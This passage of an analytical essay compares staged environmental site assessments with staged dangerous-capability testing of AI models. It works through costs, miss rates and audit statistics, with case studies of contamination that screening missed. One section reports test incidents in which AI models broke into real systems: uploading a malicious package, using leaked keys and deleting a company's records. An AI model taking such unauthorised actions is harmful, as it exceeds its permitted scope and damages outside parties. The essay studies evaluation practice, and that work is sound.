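The right weights are uncertain and may differ between tasks. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) also raises a practical objection. Several people can run parts of the same task separately, and it isn't always clear what counts as a single run. A developer can't know before release how much computing power a user will use. Even a perfect formula would predict only general performance, and someone would still have to find out what level makes a model useful for building a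 weapon.

### Planned access and tools

Planned access to a model is like the planned use of a site. An assessor is more careful with a site planned for flats than with one planned for a car park. Planned access indicates who could be exposed to a hazard or exploit one, but it provides little evidence of whether the hazard exists.

OpenAI requires new testing if it changes how it offers an existing model so significantly that its earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall them. OpenAI therefore intends its tests to match the access it expects to give, for instance by fine-tuning the model before releasing the weights.

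Tools matter too, because a model that can only write text may be unable to carry out an attack. Planned access is probably the most reliable record in one respect, because the developer decides what access to give, but it is also the easiest to change. A model cleared for use by a few employees may be in a public product a month later, just as a site cleared for use as a car park may later become a nursery.

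### The missing catalogue

These records all have counterparts on land, though some matches are closer than others:

| Record for a model | Counterpart on land | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a past business | General capability | An efficient or distilled model looks harmless |
| Descent | Chain of title, or an earlier test of the parent parcel | Inherited abilities and hazards | Later training adds an ability |
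| Training data | A list of materials used on the site | Which hazards to test for first | The list is incomplete, or users supply the material later |
| General scores | Assessments of similar properties | Likely strength in related tasks | A specialised model has an unusual hazard |
| Planned access and tools | Planned use of the land | Who could cause or suffer harm | The plan changes |

A site assessor knows what each entry in the records implies. For a dry cleaner, the assessor knows to suspect PCE, where to look for it and, from the 75% estimate, roughly how likely it is. Model evaluators have no comparable catalogue linking a model's training history to hazards. An evaluator who learns that a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a large collection of scientific papers can't look up what share of such models could help someone make a pathogen.

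The list of hazards is also incomplete. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Most policies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and they tended to concentrate on hazards chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Similarly, a Phase I assessor who searched the records only for dry cleaners and petrol stations could miss a tannery.

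Developers could start a catalogue that records each model's compute, ancestry, data and general scores next to the results of its most thorough evaluation. They would need to include unremarkable models as well as alarming ones, or the catalogue couldn't show how often a given history is harmless. The catalogue would also age quickly. One compiled in 2023 would have contained almost nothing about models that reason at length before answering. Dry cleaners, by contrast, have used the same solvent since the 1960s, so a finding from one shop remains informative about another decades later.

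## What does staging save, and how can its miss rate be measured?

Even without such a catalogue, we can calculate what a screen saves and what its misses cost if we assume some error rates. For land, we can also use real prices in the calculation. Finding the true error rates is much harder.

### The cost and yield of two stages

Call the price of the screen c₁ and the price of the second test c₂. Every case goes through the screen, but only flagged cases go on to the second test:

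expected cost per case = c₁ + P(trigger) × c₂

P(trigger) is the share of all cases that the screen flags, including false alarms. Staging costs less than giving every case the second test when that share is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the screen costs a tenth as much as the second test, staging saves money as long as the screen flags fewer than 90% of cases.

The two stages find a hazard only if the screen flags it and the second test then confirms it:

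overall sensitivity = sensitivity of the screen × sensitivity of the second test on flagged cases

Cases that pass the screen never get the second test, so any hazard the screen misses goes undetected, however good the second test is. Staging therefore never finds more hazards than giving the same second test to every case.

Suppose buyers are considering 1,000 sites, of which 100 are contaminated. Phase I costs $3,000 per site and flags 80% of the contaminated sites and 30% of the clean ones. Phase II costs $40,000 per site and detects 95% of the contaminated sites it covers. All these figures are assumptions.

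| Phase I result | Contaminated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 270 | 350 |
| Cleared | 20 | 630 | 650 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Phase I costs $3 million in all and Phase II at the 350 flagged sites costs $14 million, so the buyers find 76 contaminated sites for $17 million. Sampling all 1,000 sites without Phase I would cost $40 million and find 95. The extra $23 million would find 19 more sites, at about $1.2 million each. Staging is the better choice as long as a missed site costs less than that.

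The calculation slightly understates the benefit of staging. A crew with no records would not know where to drill, so sampling every site would require both phases and cost $43 million. The crew would also probably find less at the cleared sites, because Phase I would have identified no places to look. If Phase II detected contamination at only 70% of those 20 sites, the crew would find 14 more contaminated sites for the extra $26 million, or nearly $1.9 million each.

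The result also depends heavily on how common contamination is. If 750 of the 1,000 sites were contaminated, as might happen with old dry cleaners, staging would cost $30 million and find 570 of them. Sampling every site without Phase I would cost $40 million and find about 712, so each extra discovery would cost only about $70,000. This supports the consultants' habit of treating nearly every former dry cleaner as a REC.

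### Where to set the trigger

Buyers can also lower the trigger, for instance by sampling every site with any past industrial use. That catches more contaminated sites but causes more false alarms. The table adds a higher and a lower trigger to the example, again with assumed error rates.

| Trigger | Screen's sensitivity | False alarms among clean sites | Sites sampled | Total cost | Contaminated sites found | Cost per extra site found, compared with the row above |
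|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 5% | 95 | $6.8m | 47.5 | – |
| Middle | 80% | 30% | 350 | $17.0m | 76 | $0.36m |
| Low | 95% | 60% | 635 | $28.4m | 90.25 | $0.80m |
| Sample everywhere | – | – | 1,000 | $40.0m | 95 | $2.44m |

If each missed site costs $1 million, the low trigger has the lowest total cost. Including missed sites, it comes to about $38 million, compared with $41 million for the middle trigger and $45 million for sampling everywhere. When misses become more expensive, lowering the trigger is usually the first thing to try. Dropping the screen and sampling everywhere makes sense only if a miss costs more than about $2.4 million.

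### What the two phases cost on land

LightBox EDR's *2023 Benchmark Survey of Environmental Due Diligence Professionals* (2023) found that in May 2023 a standard Phase I assessment cost $3,083 on average and took 16 business days. In 2005, EPA expected the average cost under its new rule to be just under $2,200.

The best cost figures for Phase II come from *Contamination Discovery Rates* (Peacock, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), a survey by 15 consulting firms that belong to the Environmental Bankers Association. Across 1,602 sites, Phase II cost $12,785 on average and ranged from $4,100 to $60,000. These figures cover only the first investigation at each site, so the full cost is higher where crews had to return.

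Phase II therefore costs about four times as much as Phase I, whereas the example assumed about 13 times. With the real average prices and the example's middle trigger, sampling everywhere would cost only about $275,000 per extra site found, well below the cost of some cleanups. Peacock (2020) describes a 1980s block of flats built on the site of a dry-cleaning plant. City directories were the only source to mention the plant, and they listed it there from as early as 1947 until 1975. Phase II found significant contamination, and the cleanup took three years and cost more than $850,000.

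But the cost of a miss can differ from the cost of the cleanup. A buyer who learns of the solvent before the sale can walk away or ask for a lower price, so a miss may well cost that buyer the full $850,000. Somebody has to clean up the site either way, so the added cost to society is the harm done during the delay, as solvent spreads and residents breathe the vapour. That harm could be larger or smaller than the cleanup bill.

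Assessments also delay buyers. In LightBox EDR's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that speed mattered more than price in winning clients for Phase I work, and 25% charged extra for faster delivery. A buyer who could lose a property to a rival may care more about three weeks of sampling than about $12,785.

Compulsory sampling, which the federal rule leaves out, would be expensive. A commenter quoted in EPA's replies to public comments cited an agency estimate of 240,000 Phase I assessments a year. At the average prices from the two surveys, that many Phase I assessments would cost about $740 million, and a Phase II assessment at every site would add about $3.1 billion. (The count is about two decades older than the prices, so this gives only a rough idea of the scale.)

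### How often suspicion leads to sampling, and sampling to contamination

There appears to be no published national figure for the share of Phase I assessments that find a REC. LightBox (2025) offers narrower evidence from a survey of consultants about PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals that assessors have only recently begun to look for. In the survey, 55% said they recommended Phase II for PFAS in fewer than 10% of their assessments, and only 1% did so in more than 30%. One respondent mentioned "pushback" when the evidence of a release was less than definite. This suggests that the cost of Phase II affects how much evidence assessors require before recommending it, as well as whether clients follow their advice.

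Much more is known about what crews find when they sample. Peacock and colleagues collected results from 1,755 properties of 11 types with a reputation for contamination. Laboratories found some contamination at 80% of them and contamination above a regulatory level at 54%. The 54% figure is higher than in the association's earlier surveys, which Peacock and colleagues attribute mainly to more frequent sampling of soil gas. If they are right, Phase II sampling probably missed contamination at some of the properties that earlier surveys counted as clean.

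The rate varies a lot with the reason for suspicion. In *Phase II Investigations*, Peacock's earlier analysis of 1,167 investigations found contaminant levels above a standard at 52 of 97 dry cleaners but only 8 of 41 sites with hydraulic car lifts. If every investigation cost the recent average of $12,785, each confirmed case would cost about $24,000 at the dry cleaners and $66,000 at the sites with lifts. Lifts may still be worth sampling, but a buyer with money for only one investigation should usually choose the dry cleaner.

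### Are frontier models too few and too dangerous to screen?

The same arithmetic seems to favour running every expensive test on every frontier model. There are few such models, so the total cost would be modest, and a single miss could be catastrophic.

Developers do not appear to publish what their in-depth evaluations cost, so the costs used here are assumptions. Suppose an in-depth evaluation costs $5 million and a screen $100,000, one model in ten is dangerous, and the error rates are the same as in the first example. Staging would then cost $1.85 million per model instead of $5 million. Compared with staging, testing every model in depth would cost about $166 million more for each additional dangerous model found.

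That is far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. But a missed capability causes harm only if somebody misuses it or the model acts on it. If the harm would be $1 billion, testing every model in depth pays for itself only if a miss has at least a 1 in 6 chance of causing it. If the harm would be $100 billion, a 1 in 600 chance is enough. The argument for testing every model in depth is therefore strong for anyone who takes the largest harms seriously, even if they consider them unlikely.

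The usual reply is that a shortage of specialists in virology or hacking, and of time before a release, limits testing more than money does. If the number of expert hours is fixed, testing every model means testing each one less thoroughly.

Suppose a team has 60 expert-weeks a year and 20 models to assess. It could spend three weeks on each model, or it could screen them all automatically and spend more than eight weeks on each of the seven that the screen flags. If three weeks of work finds 60% of dangerous capabilities and eight weeks finds 95%, the first plan has a sensitivity of 60%. The second plan, with a screen that catches 80%, has a sensitivity of 76%. Staging finds more here because it allows a more thorough second test. The rule that staging never finds more holds only when the second test is equally thorough under both plans.

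This is a good reason to stage tests of a developer's many minor versions and updates, but a weaker reason to skip in-depth tests of the one or two models a year that extend the frontier, because those tests alone would take only part of the team's time. The shortage of experts is also partly the developer's choice. A company can't find another 20 virologists in the month before a release, but it can hire and train them over several years.

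### When the test itself does harm

Costly tests can also cause damage. Solvent that has sunk through the ground sometimes collects on top of a layer of clay. If a crew drills through the clay, the hole can give the solvent a path into cleaner groundwater below. Crews reduce this risk by stopping above the layer where they can and by sealing their holes. Adding the expected harm of the second test, h, to its price gives:

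expected cost per case = c₁ + P(trigger) × (c₂ + h)

Suppose one investigation in 200 spreads contamination and does $500,000 in damage, so h is $2,500. In the first example, sampling everywhere involves 650 more investigations than staging, which would add about $1.6 million in expected harm. The break-even cost of a miss would rise only slightly, from $1.2 million to $1.3 million.

Tests of AI models have already caused harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. All four happened in exercises built by the testing company Irregular, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

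In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most users of the Python programming language install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords or keys leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The other two models also broke into outsiders' systems, though one stopped when it identified the systems as real.

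According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute deliberately gave it internet access. Including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, there have been at least six incidents in which a test harmed or intruded on outsiders.

Such incidents are rare per run. Anthropic's first review, published in July, covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But a developer runs many tests on each model, so the risk per model is much higher. The people harmed were outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from testing.

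Staging would have done little to prevent these incidents, because Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before a release, whatever the results of earlier tests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been properly cut off from the internet. Isolation therefore seems a better remedy than testing less, especially since the incidents also revealed reckless behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from its other pre-release checks.

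### Why confirmed cases do not reveal the missed ones

The calculations so far assumed that the screen's sensitivity was known, but staged testing makes it hard to measure. In the first example, Phase II finds 76 contaminated sites, all of which Phase I had flagged. An analyst who looked only at the sampled sites would therefore estimate Phase I's sensitivity at 100%. The true figure is 80%, but the 20 contaminated sites that Phase I missed are among the 650 that nobody sampled.

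Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises whenever the result of one test determines who gets the more reliable one. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed the problem for medical tests in 1983 and showed how to correct for it. An analyst works out what share of the verified patients had the disease, separately for those with positive and negative results on the first test. The analyst then applies each share to all the patients with that result, whether or not anyone verified them. For a screen, the corrected formula is:

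sensitivity = hazards among flagged cases / (hazards among flagged cases + cleared cases × share of cleared cases that are hazardous)

If nobody has tested any cleared cases, the last quantity is unknown and no correction is possible. The method also assumes that patients with the same result are equally likely to be ill whether or not they were verified.

The survey by Peacock and colleagues covered only properties where somebody had already decided to sample, so it can't show how often unsampled properties were contaminated. It does show that suspicion is often justified. Peacock and colleagues describe their results as statistical validation of the importance of Phase II, and say that the results lend credence to the warning signs that assessors treat as RECs. The consulting firms that supplied the data also sell Phase II investigations.

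Suppose the 1,755 sampled properties had come from a batch of 5,000, and Phase I had cleared the other 3,245. About 948 of the sampled properties, or 54%, had contamination above a regulatory level. Phase I would have caught 97% of the contaminated properties in the batch if 1% of the cleared ones were also above that level, but only 59% if 20% were. The survey's figure would be 54% in both cases.

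### What an audit sample can show

A regulator can estimate how many contaminated sites Phase I missed by auditing a random sample of the sites it cleared. In the first example, suppose the regulator picks 130 of the 650 cleared sites at random and pays a total of $5.2 million for Phase II at all of them. On average, four will be contaminated. If Phase II detects all four, the regulator can estimate that 4/130, or about 3%, of the cleared sites are contaminated, or 20 sites. Phase I flagged 80 contaminated sites, so its estimated sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%.

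The sensitivity estimate from a single audit would often be inaccurate. The crew would find between two and six contaminated sites about 85% of the time. Finding two would give an estimate of 89%, and finding six would give 73%. Any of these results would still be far more informative than the apparent 100%.

Phase II misses don't change the estimate of Phase I's sensitivity if Phase II misses the same share of contaminated sites in both groups. If it misses 5%, for example, it finds 76 contaminated sites among the flagged ones and the audit implies 19 among the cleared ones, so the estimated sensitivity is still 80%. But Phase II probably misses a larger share at cleared sites, where the crew has little idea where to drill. The audit would then overestimate Phase I's sensitivity.

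The selection also has to be random. A bank that sampled cleared sites only when a loan officer had doubts would probably find more contamination than a random audit would, and so overestimate the screen's miss rate. If owners could refuse sampling, the bank might instead underestimate the miss rate, because owners who suspected contamination would be the most likely to refuse.

If an audit finds nothing, it still sets a limit on the miss rate. Let p be the share of cleared cases that are hazardous. The chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

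upper limit on p = 3/n

With 100 clean audits, the regulator could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the cleared sites were contaminated. In the example, that is about 20 sites, so the sensitivity of Phase I would be at least 80%. To be equally confident that fewer than five of the 650 cleared sites were contaminated, the regulator would need about 290 clean audits, at a cost of nearly $12 million. The simple rule would give an even higher number of audits, because it doesn't account for 290 audits covering a large part of the group.

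An audit can be more efficient if it concentrates on cases that only just passed. Suppose 150 of the cleared sites were close to the trigger and 15 of them are contaminated, while only five of the other 500 are. If the regulator audits 100 of the first group and 30 of the second, it should find about ten contaminated sites, compared with four if it picked 130 sites at random. To estimate the total, the regulator counts each contaminated site found in the first group as 1.5 sites and each one found in the second as about 17. It can't skip the second group, because contamination at sites that looked entirely safe would reveal the most serious fault in the screen.

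A national audit would be cheap. Investigating 300 randomly chosen cleared sites at the average price of $12,785 would cost about $3.8 million. Spread over 240,000 Phase I assessments, that is $16 each, less than the $52 to $58 that EPA expected its 2005 rule to add to the price of an assessment. If all 300 sites were clean, the upper limit on the share of cleared sites that are contaminated would be about 1%. The main obstacle is probably getting owners' consent. An owner whose land has just passed Phase I has little to gain from letting a crew drill, and a discovery could bring a large cleanup bill.

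### An early estimate of misses in Superfund

The closest thing to a measured miss rate for land comes from the Superfund programme, which also screens sites in stages. EPA says it screens out most of the sites it assesses for its national priority list. In *The Front End of Superfund* (1989), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, estimated that the programme had wrongly rejected between 240 and 2,000 sites that needed cleanup. The programme's inventory held more than 31,000 sites at the time, and 1,224 were on the priority list.

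If every listed site belonged on the list, these figures would put the sensitivity of the process between 38% and 84%, and even the higher figure would mean that it had missed about one in six of the sites it should have caught. The calculation is rough because it ignores sites that EPA had not finished assessing. Superfund is also meant to find sites that need federal action, which is a higher bar than a REC.

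The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that recent changes meant to speed up the work would probably lead to more misses. It argued that better information at the start would cost little compared with a few Superfund cleanups. Officials had resisted a wider search for sites partly because they already had more than they could assess. In effect, they let their workload decide how widely to search, rather than the consequences of missing a site. EPA now has an even cheaper check that can come before the first formal assessment, and one of its stated benefits is avoiding more expensive assessments that prove unnecessary. It saves money in the same way as Phase I, but nobody can know how many sites it wrongly screens out without testing some of the sites it rejects.

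### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for incidents like those in its cybersecurity tests was itself a staged screen, and its first version missed one. For the July review, an AI agent searched for test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic scanned the records of those runs. The search missed a set of transcripts that also had access, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material requested by METR, which was starting an independent investigation, so the request served as an unplanned check on the search.

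Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. If reading a transcript closely takes 100 times as much compute as the first check, the two stages together take about 3% as much as reading everything closely, which would be impractical at this scale.

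The wider search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show that the search is highly sensitive. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

A random audit would hardly help here because the incidents are so rare. About 472 million transcripts passed the first stage without being flagged. If Anthropic read 3,000 of them closely and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of missed incidents would be 1 in 1,000, which still allows 472,000 missed incidents. To lower that limit to 100 incidents, Anthropic would have to read about 14 million transcripts and find nothing. That is more transcripts than the first stage flagged. Anthropic would learn much more for the same effort by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search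 catches.

### Why a few models are not enough

Frontier models present the opposite difficulty, because there are too few of them to audit. Suppose a developer gives the in-depth test to ten models that its screen cleared, and all ten pass. The exact upper limit on the hazard rate among models that the screen clears is still 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 models. At ten a year, that would take 30 years, and the early results would be useless long before then.

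Even that overstates what ten audits can show, because the formula assumes they are independent draws from the same population. Successive models from one company often share data, training methods and code, so a flaw in the screen may affect all of them or none. Models also change quickly, so a screen that worked on last year's models may fail on this year's.

Developers could pool their results to get more cases, but this would mix different models, screens and standards of elicitation. They could also count each hazard separately, so that ten models tested in depth in biology, cybersecurity and AI research would provide 30 results. However, a clean result in biology is little evidence about cybersecurity.

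Two other ways to measure the miss rate don't require many new models. Researchers can plant a hidden ability or fault in a model and see whether the screen finds it, or they can run both the screen and the more intensive test on the same models and compare the scores. The first method tests the screen only on problems that researchers thought of, which may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. The second tests it on real capabilities, but the comparison is only as reliable as the more intensive test.

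For the few models at the frontier, the most informative audit is to give the in-depth test to every model that the screen clears. This removes most of the savings from staging for those models, but any hazard it finds would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A developer could then use the results to decide how far to trust the screen on the many minor versions, as long as they are similar enough to the audited models.

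## Which hazards have records reviews and site visits missed?

Audit samples are rare, so most known misses are sites where contamination was found later, often by accident. These cases can show why a records review and a site visit fail, but not how often.

Few of the best-documented cases involve a commercial Phase I assessment, because clients usually keep the reports private. Most of the evidence comes from government programmes that used similar methods to decide which land needed no sampling.

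### Chemical shells in a Washington suburb

During the First World War, the US Army developed and tested chemical weapons at American University in Washington, DC, and on nearby land. Most of the land had returned to private owners by October 1920, and part of it became Spring Valley, a neighbourhood with about 1,200 private homes. According to *Environmental Contamination* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the Army twice concluded that it had no evidence of large burials there.

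The Army first reached that conclusion in 1986, when the university was about to start the largest construction project in its history and feared that there were munitions under the campus. The university's own search of the records was inconclusive, so it asked the Army for help. The Army interviewed the officials who had done the search, consulted military libraries and the National Archives, and commissioned a review of wartime aerial photographs. It decided that any buried material probably amounted to small quantities and that no further action was needed. The Army's investigation predated the first ASTM standard for Phase I assessments by seven years, but it relied on much the same sources as a formal Phase I assessment.

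In January 1993, a utility contractor working elsewhere in Spring Valley dug up buried munitions. Within weeks the Army had removed 141 pieces, 43 of them suspected chemical weapons. The Army had always known about the testing, but its 1986 search had not established where soldiers buried the leftover material. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which cleans up former military land, then listed 53 suspect locations. It worked partly from the documents the Army had reviewed in 1986, so those documents probably contained clues that the first reviewers had missed.

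Beyond reviewing records, the Corps searched about 490 properties with metal detectors, selected about 840 buried objects for excavation, and took 260 soil samples at 15 of the suspect locations. The digging turned up one suspected chemical weapon and ten spent munitions. In June 1995, the Army decided that Spring Valley needed no further action, apart from one area that it cleared a year later.

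In 1997 the District of Columbia's government published a report criticising the investigation. When the Corps checked its work, it found that it had put one of the 53 locations in the wrong place. The correct spot was on a property on Glenbrook Road owned by South Korea. Pits there and along the boundary with the house next door contained 667 pieces of ordnance, 25 of them chemical weapons, and 101 bottles of chemicals, including mustard agent. The estimated cost of the whole cleanup rose from about $21 million in 1997 to $125 million in 2002.

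An error like this can be harder to catch than a missing record, because the file shows that somebody investigated the location and found nothing. People were living nearby in the meantime, and ATSDR, a federal agency that studies the health effects of toxic substances, later evaluated the possible exposure of workers who developed 4825 Glenbrook Road in 1992 and 1993 and of a family who lived there from 1994 to 1999.

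### A thermometer factory that became a day-care centre

Officials in Franklin Township, New Jersey, knew where the hazard was. Accutherm had made mercury thermometers there until 1994, when it told the state's environmental department that it had stopped. ATSDR's *Mercury Exposure Investigation Using Serial Urine Testing and Medical Records Review* (2007) describes what happened next. In 1995, the department ordered Accutherm to clean up the site. When the company failed to comply, the department referred the site to EPA, which inspected it and reported in January 1996 that it posed no immediate threat to human health. After the building was sold and renovated, a day-care centre called Kiddie Kollege opened there in January 2004 and took children as young as eight months.

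The state received its first indoor air results on 28 July 2006. Air in the kitchen and the children's rooms contained 7.0 to 11.4 micrograms of mercury vapour per cubic metre, 35 to 57 times the level ATSDR considers safe for long-term exposure. The centre closed the same day. In the first urine tests, 22 of 72 children had mercury above the reference level health officials had chosen. Their levels fell after they left the building, and officials did not expect the measured amounts to harm their health.

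ATSDR does not mention any Phase I assessment by a buyer. The owner argued in court that nobody had told him about the contamination when he bought the site in the 1990s, according to WHYY's *Courts consider responsibility for toxic site*. A competent Phase I assessment would very probably have flagged likely contamination, since a thermometer factory is at least as strong a clue as a dry cleaner and the state had a cleanup order on file. But a search of the state's list of contaminated sites alone might have missed the site, because it had apparently come off that list, according to the advocacy group PEER.

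EPA's 1996 finding of "no immediate threat" was a judgement about a closed factory and did not mean that the building was suitable for infants. ATSDR's *Success Story*, a short account of the case, attributes the incident largely to a breakdown in communication. More investigation in 1996 might have helped, but so would a rule requiring someone to reread the file before the building changed use.

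In 2014, a judge ordered several past and present owners to pay $6.13 million, including $4.09 million in punitive damages against Accutherm and its owner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *N.J. day-care owners, factory liable for $6 million cleanup*, 2014). In January 2016, an appeals court overturned part of the outcome because there was too little evidence to hold the head of one company personally liable without a trial, according to the MGKF Litigation Blog. That May, the appeals court also ruled that the state agency and the township were not liable for failing to stop the centre from opening (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *N.J., Glouco town off the hook in toxic day-care case*, 2016).

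### Former military sites cleared on thin evidence

Spring Valley is one of thousands of properties that the US military once used and no longer owns. The Corps screens such properties with a procedure much like Phase I. Its staff are supposed to consult records, contact the owner and visit the site. If they find no sign of a hazard that the military caused, the property needs no further study. By 2002, the Corps had cleared more than 4,000 properties this way.

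GAO examined a random sample of 603 of these files for a second report that year, also titled *Environmental Contamination* (2002). It estimated that about 38% of the clearances, or 1,468 of 3,840, lacked a sound basis. The files often contained no evidence of basic steps:

| Step with no evidence in the file | Estimated share of cleared properties |
|---|---|
| Contact with a local, state or federal agency about possible hazards | 90% |
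| Review of any site map, aerial photograph or ground photograph | 74% |
| Contact with all current owners | 60% |
| An adequate site visit | 18% |

The last row includes about 428 properties with no visit and 258 that staff had viewed only from a vehicle or an aircraft. A contractor flew over the site on Kasiana Island in Alaska and reported that it was heavily overgrown. When the Corps returned after clearing the site, staff found two underground tanks, several drums, and diesel products in the groundwater above acceptable limits.

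At Camp O'Reilly, a wartime base in Puerto Rico, the file for the 1992 clearance contained no sign that anyone had looked at maps or contacted the owner, the University of Puerto Rico. In 1997, the university told the Corps about several hazards. A second assessment, using the university's information and old maps, found three 15,000-gallon underground tanks, a landfill, and heavy oil contamination next to a source of drinking water.

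In other cases, the Corps had the right information but didn't follow it up. Its file on Fort Casey, in Washington State, listed a gasoline station, a paint shop and oil houses. The Corps cleared the property anyway, and there is no sign that it considered what those buildings might have left behind. The state later found hazardous waste above state cleanup levels.

One reason was that staff often didn't know which hazards to expect at a particular kind of site. A project manager in Fort Worth wrote a private guide to 14 types of property after starting the job without knowing what to look for. For a laundry, the guide listed dry-cleaning solvents and tanks. An assessor makes the same inference from the street directory in the corner shop example.

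GAO's sample provides some evidence that such guides work. In 1994, the Corps issued procedures that named several types of site as highly likely to contain unexploded munitions. Staff identified munitions as a possible hazard at 8 of 36 auxiliary airfields in the sample before the procedures and at 10 of 12 afterwards. For prisoner-of-war camps, they did so at 0 of 7 before and 5 of 8 afterwards. GAO could not establish that the procedures caused the change, and some of the newly suspected hazards may not have been real. But the increase is large for something as simple as a list, and it supports the case for building a similar catalogue for AI models.

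The programme's design was also a problem. Since 1990, the Corps had not allowed staff to sample soil or water during the first stage. Officials told GAO that they could not propose a hazardous waste cleanup project without evidence of the waste, so staff had cleared some properties where they suspected it. In a Phase I assessment, by contrast, a likely release is enough for a REC. If the first stage requires proof that only the second can provide, it will miss hazards that staff suspect.

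GAO later marked all its recommendations as implemented, and the Corps wrote more specific guidance. One recommendation was to review the old files and reassess any property whose clearance lacked support. The only change noted beside that recommendation is that the Corps now notifies owners and regulators promptly, so it is unclear how many of the doubtful clearances anyone revisited.

### PFAS and the limits of the list

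An assessor can also follow the standard and still miss a hazard that it doesn't cover. Phase I has to address petroleum products and substances that the Superfund law classes as hazardous. Until 2024, those substances did not include PFAS, which are found in some firefighting foams and many other products. EPA had treated the two best-studied ones, PFOA and PFOS, only as "pollutants or contaminants", a category that limited its power to make anyone pay for a cleanup, according to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Designation of PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*.

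Unless a client asked for PFAS to be considered as an extra, an assessor at a former fire-training ground could know that crews had sprayed PFAS foam there for years and still correctly report no REC on that account. This failure occurred in formal Phase I assessments, possibly a great many of them.

EPA designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances in a rule that took effect in July 2024. Industry groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule, arguing that EPA had overstated the risks and miscalculated the costs. On 18 August 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected every challenge in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (2026). According to the law firm Williams Mullen, the designation will stand unless the full appeals court or the Supreme Court reverses the decision. Congress or EPA could still change the designation.

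The inquiry required for new purchases now includes PFOA and PFOS. A Phase I report from 2021 is still correct about what it covered, but it provides no evidence about whether PFAS are present. The owner's legal position has changed because companies and landowners can now be liable for releases of the two chemicals, as Holland & Knight (2026) confirm in their summary of the ruling. EPA can seek the whole cost of a cleanup from one of several liable parties.

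An owner who made proper inquiries under the rules of the time has a reasonable argument for protection, but would still have to meet the other conditions. The designation does not itself require owners to test their land, so many of them will probably learn about any PFAS there only when they next try to sell the land or borrow against it.

The same problem could easily recur. EPA's rule covers only two of the thousands of PFAS, and a clean report written today may leave out a chemical that EPA adds to the list in 2030.

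### Vapour from contamination that people already knew about

An assessor or regulator may know which solvent is at a site and where it is, but overlook how its vapour could reach people. Regulators used to judge many solvent sites mainly by whether anyone might drink the groundwater or touch the soil. If the neighbourhood had piped water, they could leave contaminated groundwater under houses without measuring the indoor air.

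Regulators were slow to address vapour intrusion, the movement of vapour from the ground into buildings. EPA issued draft guidance in 2002 and a final version in 2015. Under a strategy published in 2006, New York's environmental department returned to solvent sites where it had chosen a cleanup before 2003. Those earlier choices were regulators' decisions about known contamination, not Phase I assessments, so better records would not have helped. The conceptual site model lacked a route from the groundwater to people in the buildings above.

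Phase I practice had a similar weakness. ASTM's standard excluded indoor air quality, and some consultants took this to exclude vapour from contaminated ground as well. The 2013 edition made clear that contamination can migrate as vapour. An assessor who learned in 2000 of PCE in the groundwater beneath the corner shop might have noted that the building used city water and seen little danger to anyone inside. Today the same information would be a good reason to sample soil vapour before anyone built ground-floor flats.

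Nobody appears to have counted how many Phase I assessments missed vapour in this way. Peacock and colleagues linked the rise in confirmed contamination to soil-gas sampling, but that is only indirect evidence.

### Is there a general miss rate?

Nobody appears to have published a miss rate for Phase I or audited a random sample of commercial properties with clean reports.

The closest example of testing land regardless of its records is Spring Valley. In 2001, after residents demanded it, the Corps agreed to test the soil of all 1,483 properties for arsenic, which some of the chemical weapons contained. By April 2002, it had tested 1,316 properties, and about 160, or 12%, needed some cleanup. A later case study on the website of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gives a similar result for the full programme. About 150 of more than 1,500 properties had patches of soil with arsenic above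 the agreed limit of 20 parts per million.

So roughly one in ten properties needed attention in a neighbourhood where the Army had declared its work finished. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary shops or warehouses, because few places have hosted a chemical weapons laboratory. The Corps had also sampled the soil before the 1995 decision, and the arsenic levels it found did not seem significantly different from natural ones. Both stages therefore missed the problem, the second partly because the Corps sampled only 15 locations.

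GAO's figure of 38% is the share of clearances with too little evidence behind them, not a miss rate. GAO stressed that a questionable clearance does not mean that the property is contaminated. Some of those properties are probably clean, and some properties with well-documented files may be contaminated. GAO already had a random sample of cleared properties, which is the hard part of an audit. Drilling at even 100 of them would have given the best available estimate of how often this kind of screen clears contaminated land.

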